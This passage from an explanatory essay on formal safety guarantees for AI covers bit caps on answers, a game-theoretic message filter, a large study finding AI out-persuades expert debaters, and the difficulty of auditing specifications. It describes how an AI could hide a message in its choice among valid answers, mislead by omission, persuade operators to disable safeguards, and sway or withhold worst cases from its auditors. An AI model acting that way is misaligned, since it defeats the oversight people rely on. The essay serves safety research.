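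Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, Ammann would accept a cap on the entropy of the AI's choice between solutions. How engineers define this cap matters, because entropy is normally an average. Suppose an AI gives the expected solution to the 255-solution puzzle 999 times in 1,000 and spreads the remaining cases evenly over its other options. Its choices have an entropy of only about 0.02 bits per answer, but it can still send any letter on the one occasion that matters. Capping the number of acceptable answers is safer. With 15 acceptable answers and the option to decline, a single response can carry at most four bits.

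Another suggestion is to train the AI to prefer the simplest solution, which leaves less room for a hidden message. But an AI can also mislead people by leaving something out, which would make its answer simpler.

### What work is left

Each restriction rules out some useful work and leaves some way for the AI to influence people.

| Restriction | Useful work that remains | Remaining route to people |
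|---|---|---|
| No direct contact | Control of machines, and software that nobody has to read | Designs and reports that somebody does read |
| One provably unique answer | Calculations, checking whether a theorem is true, schedules with a rule for ties | Timing, repeated use and harmful questions |
| A cap on acceptable answers | Designs and plans with a few good versions | A few bits with every answer |
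| No chatbots | Anything with a formal test of safety | Other AI systems that the same people talk to |

Tutoring, medical advice and most writing would fail the first three tests, because there are many good ways to explain something and the reader needs the explanation. The commenter who raised the problem suspected that the proposal might amount to using such AI only where someone can prove soundness and uniqueness. If so, the commenter wanted an estimate of how much economically valuable work that would cover, but nobody seems to have made one.

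Ammann leaves chatbots out of scope, which is at least candid about what the method can do. But persuasion is still a problem for the systems that stay in scope. For example, a proof about a power grid may assume that the staff will not switch off its safeguards, and a chatbot from another company could persuade them to.

### Conversation as a game

Bajcsy and Fisac, who work on robot safety, want a guarantee that covers the conversation between the AI and the person. They treat the conversation as a game between the AI and an imaginary opponent who chooses the person's responses. The opponent picks the worst response from a set that the designers consider possible, whether or not the person is likely to give it, much as the worst-case calculations for drivers and pilots did.

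Let z be the AI's internal picture of the situation, and let the safety margin be a number that falls below zero when something has gone seriously wrong. The value of the situation is then:

V(z) = the largest, over everything the AI could do, of the smallest margin that the opponent can bring about at any later time

If V(z) is zero or more, the AI has some course of action that keeps the person safe against every response in the set. If V(z) is negative, then whatever the AI does, some response in the set can eventually make the person unsafe.

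In one of their examples, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot tells the child to put a bowl in the microwave, the child may choose a metal one, which can spark and start a fire. Suppose a glass bowl has a margin of 2 and a metal bowl a margin of −5 (invented figures). The instruction "Use a bowl" then has a worst case of −5, while "Use a microwave-safe bowl" has a worst case of 2 if the child follows it. If the set also includes a child who ignores the instruction or doesn't know what "microwave-safe" means, the worst case is −5 again.

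The designers therefore have to decide how much misunderstanding and disobedience to allow for. Bajcsy and Fisac let them choose anything from every possible human response to a narrower range of normal ones. They suggest that a designer might exclude reckless behaviour, such as knowingly doing something harmful. This exclusion seems reasonable in the metal bowl example, but it is much harder to defend when the AI is good at persuasion, because one thing the proof would need to rule out is the AI persuading someone to accept a known risk.

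An AI that always played this game would be safe but of little use, so Bajcsy and Fisac add a filter that works like the simplex architecture. A cautious fallback replaces any message that would leave it unable to keep the person safe. They prove that if the AI starts in a safe state and the person's responses stay within the assumed set, the AI will never fail, whatever the main system proposes.

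In the theorem, "failure" means a situation that the AI recognises as a possible failure. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that a chatbot may not notice when it has hurt somebody psychologically. The theorem also needs a monitor that correctly predicts whether the fallback will work, and a complete set of the responses a person might give. To build the set, they suggest asking a language model for many different replies. This would probably turn up replies that no designer had thought of, but a sample cannot show that the set is complete. A more capable AI might know of responses that the language model never produced.

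They accept much of this. Because the components are learned, they expect to offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which would not rule out very rare disasters. They also worry that someone could use the same methods to manipulate people. But they think their filter is harder to misuse because it treats likely and unlikely responses alike, so it does not need to identify the most effective message.

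*From Refusal to Recovery*, the 2025 paper on guardrails for AI agents, reports tests of related filters in simulated driving and online shopping. Those simulations are very different from an argument with a real person.

### How far AI can move people

The largest direct comparison of human and AI persuaders so far gives some idea of what the set would have to include. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The median conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes.

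The human persuaders were 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

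| Persuader | Shift in opinion, compared with a chat about something neutral |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI held to human speed and message length | About 10 points |
| AI without those limits | About 13 to 14 points |

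A limit on how easily people change their minds would have been too low if it had been based on the best human persuaders. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. A proof that assumed a maximum of 34 per cent would therefore have been wrong about the average conversation with an AI, as well as the worst one.

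The AI that Hackenburg and colleagues slowed down gives a rough test of the N-bit idea. It wrote about 350 words per conversation, compared with about 1,900 for the unrestricted AI, but still had around 70 per cent of the unrestricted AI's effect. English text carries roughly one bit per letter, because readers can guess many of the letters, so 350 words contain somewhat under 2,000 bits. If a shift of ten points counts as unsafe, N must be well below that.

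Speed seems to matter because it lets the AI make more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12, and the number of claims predicted how persuasive each type of persuader was. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people had almost no ability to tell when their partner was giving them false information. A simpler specification, requiring everything the AI tells people to be true, would be worth having, but a truthful AI could still change people's views a lot through its choice of facts.

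The effect extended to behaviour when little was at stake. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither they nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new donation. This is less reassuring for a safety proof than for an election months away, because an operator needs to stay persuaded only long enough to override an interlock.

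Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations with an AI would sustain its persuasive effect or add to it. If they do, a limit based on single conversations would be too low for an operator who works with the same AI every day.

The measured shifts are averages, however, and a proof needs a limit for the most easily persuaded person. An average shift of ten points could mean that everybody moved by ten points, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. The volunteers were also discussing policies and small donations with a stranger, and people may be much harder to persuade when their job or somebody's life depends on the decision. But the AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments followed strategies the researchers had given them, and a system that searched for its own might be more persuasive.

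This evidence does not support assuming a narrow set of responses for anyone the AI can talk to at length. In the chemical plant, a cautious proof would let the operator's response rate take any value from 0 to 1, because the AI might persuade the operator that the alarm is false. The proof would then depend on the interlock alone, so the operator must not be able to switch it off. Adding a second operator would help only if the AI could not talk to both.

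### The people who check the specification

The method requires some people to talk to the AI, because somebody must read the specifications and assumptions on which every proof rests. Ammann wants tools that help a small team audit the work of a large fleet of AI agents by pointing out hidden assumptions, borderline cases and counterexamples. Other tools would help people state goals they have never put into words. Ammann does not want AI to write the models without supervision, because it might introduce errors by accident or on purpose.

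The available evidence suggests that people are poor at judging specifications. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, gave 62 people, some of them experts in formal methods, formal specifications for a player in a simple game of capture the flag. Participants had to judge whether each specification would keep the player out of harm and let it complete its task, and on average they were right about 45 per cent of the time. They tended to approve specifications, so they were right more often about valid ones than faulty ones. Those who knew formal methods were especially likely to be overconfident.

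Writing specifications is difficult too. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how students and researchers understood a logic that engineers often use to describe behaviour over time. The most common errors came when people translated English into the logic, and an error at that step becomes part of the specification.

A tendency to approve can make a review much less useful. Suppose that one draft specification in five has a serious fault, and that reviewers approve 90 per cent of the good drafts and 60 per cent of the faulty ones (again, invented figures). Of every 100 drafts, they approve 72 good ones and 12 faulty ones. About 14 per cent of the approved specifications are then faulty, compared with 20 per cent before the review, and the proofs that follow will be correct even when the specification is faulty.

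AI can help with this as well as make it worse. Lahiri argues in *Intent Formalization* (2026) that the gap between what users want and what programs do is now the main obstacle to reliable AI-written code. Lahiri reports that language models can write specifications at many levels of formality, and that automated measures can judge a specification's quality at least as well as experts. Developers also got more benchmark problems right when a tool worked out the specification with them step by step. But the open challenges Lahiri lists include moving beyond benchmark problems and validating specifications automatically.

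One way to spare reviewers from reading logic is to show them concrete cases. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. Given the numbers 3, 1 and 2, a program could return 1, 1 and 1 and still meet the specification. Most people would notice the mistake in that output, but many might miss it in a formula. A tool that finds such cases could have exposed the faulty specification for the insulin pump by presenting a case in which a patient receives ten times the right dose and the specification still holds.

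This works best where people can recognise a wrong answer. Anybody can tell that 1, 1 and 1 is not a sorted version of 3, 1 and 2. But it takes a doctor to judge whether a night of glucose readings is acceptable for a particular patient, and doctors may disagree.

The AI can persuade the reviewer too. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI with the wrong goals might influence the judgement of the people who audit it. The one-bit rule doesn't help, because an auditor needs far more than a yes or a no to understand a specification. Counterexamples are safer than explanations, because a simple program can confirm that the specification allows the case shown, whoever found it. But the program cannot confirm that the AI has shown the auditor the worst case it has found.
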